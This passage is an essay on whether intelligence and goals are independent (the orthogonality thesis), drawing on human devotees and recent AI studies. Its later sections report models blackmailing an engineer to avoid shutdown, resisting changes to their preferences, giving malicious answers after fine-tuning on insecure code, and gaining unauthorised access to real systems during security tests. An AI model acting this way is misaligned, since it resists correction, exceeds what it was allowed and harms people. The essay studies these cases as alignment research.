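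For minds far above the human level, Armstrong uses a different argument, which imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI that wanted to count sand could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that would get the most sand counted. Together they would amount to a superintelligent sand-counter. Anyone who thinks no such thing could exist has to explain why nobody could build the Oracle, or why it would be useless to a sand-counter. This is a good argument, but it still depends on the earlier step, because it needs a human-level AI with the strange goal to ask the questions.

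For some AI designs, evidence from human lives would not be needed to show that intelligence and goals are independent. If an AI consisted of a general planner and a separate formula for scoring outcomes, engineers could change its goal by changing the formula. Armstrong accepts that neural networks and human beings do not separate so neatly into these two parts, and today's language models are neural networks.

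### Human minds as a tight cluster

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that human lives are the right evidence. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have very different personalities, he notes, but someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose. He thinks human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster" among possible minds, and that people overestimate the differences between them because they have never seen a mind outside that cluster.

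He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have treated her attractiveness as a fact about her rather than about human men, but a giant insect would have no reason to notice it. Someone who argues that no machine would count sand forever, because it would get bored, may be making the same mistake.

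Arbital goes further and presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about the "logical design space" of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 descriptions, and each is another chance that some mind wants paperclips. The entry acknowledges that this argument would apply to any property of a mind, not only its goals. Having many candidates also doesn't help if none can have the property. There are infinitely many computer programs, but Alan Turing proved that none can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

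On the design-space reading, human lives can support the thesis much more than they can undermine it. One clear case of an intelligent person devoted to a narrow end would support it, but finding no such person would be evidence only about human minds, which are one part of the space of possible minds.

But we can infer very little from this reading about the machines that people will actually build, which are not a random sample of possible minds. The models built so far resemble one another. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models from more than twenty laboratories questions with many equally good one-word answers. On one question, 95% of the answers were "oak". When models were asked about condiments, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard". Choosing a condiment is very different from choosing a purpose in life, but the models all learned from human writing,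 so they may be more like Arendt and Hill than Bostrom's imaginary machines are.

### The case for learning from people

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who study how to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, think researchers have neglected evidence from humans. People are general intelligences that reliably come to care about particular things in the world, so some process must make this happen. A person's genes cannot contain a description of his daughter, for example, yet he will probably love her. Evolution gave him fairly crude rewards and a brain that learns, which together somehow produced a goal that neither contained.

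Pope and Turner want to understand that process well enough to use it. An engineer who understood it that well could build a machine that wanted to make diamonds, or one that pressed green buttons forever. On this view, the most useful thing to learn from Roman Opałka is how a painter with ordinary drives came to care so much about reaching 7,777,777, whatever his final goal was.

Parents love children who are completely in their power, and some people give up meat for the sake of animals that can do nothing for them. These cases weigh against the critics' reply that people treat one another well for reasons that would not apply to a powerful machine, such as having roughly equal power. Critics also cite humans' shared evolutionary history, but engineers may be able to reproduce what evolution produced without repeating the process. The Wright brothers built a flying machine without evolving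 a bird, and the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for a cargo plane, which can carry far more than any bird.

Rare people might also show how far a trait could be pushed. Picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and picking the most single-minded person out of a million takes about twenty. If so little selection makes a large difference, an engineer who understood what causes the trait might be able to go much further. This could be too optimistic, because a trait that varies a lot among people may still have a limit, just as the existence of very tall people does not show that anyone could grow to ten metres.

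The main weakness of this approach is that it needs a detailed account of human motives, which nobody has yet. Allport described how a sailor can come to love the sea through his job, and Cushman described how people adopt reasons that fit what they have already done. Neither explained what happens in the brain in enough detail for an engineer to copy it.

### How devotees differ from sand-counters

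Every devotee has the drives that evolution gave people. These drives may be why it is so hard to find people devoted to arbitrary ends, since someone who counts gravel gets bored, lonely and hungry, and each of these feelings is a reason to do something else. Bostrom's machine need not have these feelings. But human drives also keep people going. The cyclists who rode through a Quebec winter did so partly because their self-esteem was at stake. A machine without such feelings would need something else to keep it at its task.

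People also vary in ability much less than possible minds do. Someone who tested water only between 10°C and 90°C would never see it freeze or boil. Similarly, a study of people at every level of ability, up to John von Neumann's, could miss a change in goals that begins only far above his level.

Devotees depend on other people too. Jain nuns cannot eat unless laypeople cook for them, and Opałka needed museums and collectors to buy his paintings. This dependence favours ends that other people can understand or at least tolerate. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems as they constrain people. An AI that counted grains of sand and had its own power supply would not need anyone to understand its goal. Present AI models do depend on the companies that run them, however, and a company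 has more direct control over a model than anyone has over a human devotee, because it can retrain a model whose behaviour it dislikes.

Finally, no devotee is a maximiser, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines as an agent that always chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. A strategy's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The paper calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption" that an AI would behave like this, and questions the usual argument that sufficiently optimised agents must.

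Opałka was certainly not a maximiser, since he ignored the obvious ways to paint more numbers. A Jain nun does not try to sweep as much ground as she can. The orthogonality thesis does not require maximisers, but the story of a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips does. Human lives give that story little support, because even the most devoted people do a certain amount each day and then stop.

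### How much a devotee should change one's mind

We can use Bayes' rule to see what human devotees do show. Suppose there are only three possibilities. Under full independence, intelligence never pushes minds towards particular ends. Under late convergence, it does so only far above the human level. Under early convergence, it already does so at the human level.

The evidence is that capable people devote their lives to very different narrow ends. The table gives invented figures for how likely we would be to find such people if each hypothesis were true. To update, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by that likelihood, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

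| Hypothesis | Chance of finding capable devotees | Probability afterwards, starting at one third each | Probability afterwards, starting at 5%, 5% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 99% | 49.7% | 34.9% |
| Late convergence | 95% | 47.7% | 33.5% |
| Early convergence | 5% | 2.5% | 31.7% |

The evidence counts so heavily against early convergence that even someone who began 90% sure of it should end up thinking it is probably false. But the evidence barely separates the other two hypotheses, favouring full independence over late convergence by only 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04 to 1.

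Finding more devotees would do little to favour full independence over late convergence. The 95% reflects doubt about whether late convergence allows for human devotees at all, and once the first few have settled that question, another hundred are no surprise. It would therefore be a mistake to count each devotee separately, which would make a hundred of them favour full independence by about 62 to 1 (1.042¹⁰⁰).

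The result also depends on how we define early convergence. In a milder version, human-level minds can want many different things, but only things in which they see some good. Opałka and the Jain nuns fit this version very well, so the probability of finding capable devotees might be 95% under it too. If we add it as a fourth hypothesis and give each a prior probability of 25%, its probability rises to about 32%, close to the 34% for full independence. A capable person whose end was clearly arbitrary would count against it. Robert Shields is the nearest candidate, but he sometimes said his diary would be useful to the human race.

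### Whether abler AI models want the same things

To distinguish between full independence and late convergence, researchers would have to compare minds across a much wider range of ability than people cover. AI models let them begin to do this. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's choices, where a utility is a number expressing how much the model values an outcome.

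In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

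The choices of more capable models fitted this pattern better. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the triples tested, as one would expect from Jessica Taylor's argument from consistency. More capable models also had more similar preferences. Taken at face value, this similarity counts against the no-correlation claim, because you could partly predict a model's preferences from its capability.

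Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models became more alike because they learned from much the same text. If so, shared training explains the trend better than intelligent minds independently discovering the same truth. Comparing models of different sizes from a single family should reduce this problem, since their training is more similar. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) did this for three families and found no systematic relationship between a model's size and its willingness to endorse limits on human rights.

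*The One-Word Census* also suggests that training contributes to conformity. The most conformist models were assistants that major laboratories had trained heavily after the initial stage of learning from text, while the least conformist had received little such training or had been given a particular persona. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist from one release to the next, but the fifth generation of Claude models reversed the trend. If intelligence alone caused the conformity, a newer and more capable generation should not have been less conformist.

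### Whether a model's preferences are goals

Some critics doubt that Mazeika and colleagues measured values at all. In one of the group's more disturbing results, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it had to choose one outcome or the other. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) allowed GPT-4o to give a neutral answer, the model valued lives from different countries equally. Similarly, a person who has to choose which of two strangers to save doesn't necessarily think the other matters less.

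In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes in the course of a larger task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. In a related experiment that ranked countries, the smallest model's rankings changed least from task to task, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, changed most. A model whose priorities depend on the task would be a poor example of a fixed final goal, as would a nun whose priorities differed between the chapel and the kitchen.

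The best evidence of a human devotee's final goal was what they would give up for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a similar test on seven models. They first measured each model's preferences well enough to predict about 94% of its further choices. Then they asked it to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared pairs of entries. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

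The models could have done better, because urging them to make an effort produced the winning entry 77% of the time. They may have disregarded a promise from an imaginary sponsor. But when winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only about 40% of comparisons with those written when no outcome was mentioned. So some outcomes did affect their work, though Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful ones that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Subtler preferences like those Mazeika and colleagues found seem more like a person's answers to a questionnaire than Opałka's devotion to his numbers.

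This also weakens the evidence from these models for the stability claim. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, much as Gandhi refuses the pill. They did not find that the models would act to prevent such a future, and a model that will not write a better essay to further a preference may not do much to protect that preference.

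### Whether training can give a model a chosen goal

Armstrong's saint and charity worker are examples of deliberately changing a mind's goals. AI developers now routinely try to do this, and they often change more or less than they intended.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave human beings. This did not happen when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was just as flawed in those examples, so the apparent motive for writing it seems to be what spread to other subjects.

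That is a problem for Armstrong's paperclip surgery, which is supposed to replace one goal and leave the rest of the mind unchanged. If a model's motives are connected in this way, teaching it to value paperclips above lives might also change its honesty or patience. Those changes would not rule out a capable paperclip-maker, since GPT-4o could still answer questions after its training, and a malicious agent can plan.

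Training can also change a model too little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

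The most efficient training consisted of conversations in which the AI gave careful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma, and faced no temptations itself. This worked as well on the dilemmas as a set of transcripts 28 times as large, and did better on a separate, broader test of the model's behaviour. Rewarding Armstrong's saint for saintly acts might therefore produce a machine that behaves well mainly in situations like those in its training. To change what it does elsewhere, engineers might have to teach it why saints act as they do, roughly as the Terapanth teachers do when they tell a novice that she sweeps out of compassion.

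In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing different written accounts of how a model should behave, then gave them all the same training in good behaviour. Models that had started with different accounts could end up with different values. This supports a modest version of Armstrong's step, since the same training in conduct did not fix what the models valued. But the values came from accounts that people had written for an AI assistant, so they were not arbitrary.

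Other results are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to choose a machine's goals. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs. The model behaved worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and did not extend to more realistic tests. Documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference on those tests either. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later training, so the outcome may depend on the model or the documents. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment, meaning how well their goals match what people intend.

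Capable models can still pursue a narrow task too far. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them partly to poor security and partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The models' ability did not make them see that the task wasn't worth the harm, though they were running without their usual safeguards. Because the testers had set the task, the models resemble a hired copyist who breaks into a shop for ink more than one who copies out of devotion.

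Researchers could ask a model whether it has a goal of its own, but its answers may be no more reliable than a devotee's. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so their written reasoning may reveal less about why they act. His team therefore examines the activity inside the network while the model works. If they learn to recognise a goal there, they could check whether it was present before the model gave a reason for it, which nobody has been able to do for a human devotee.
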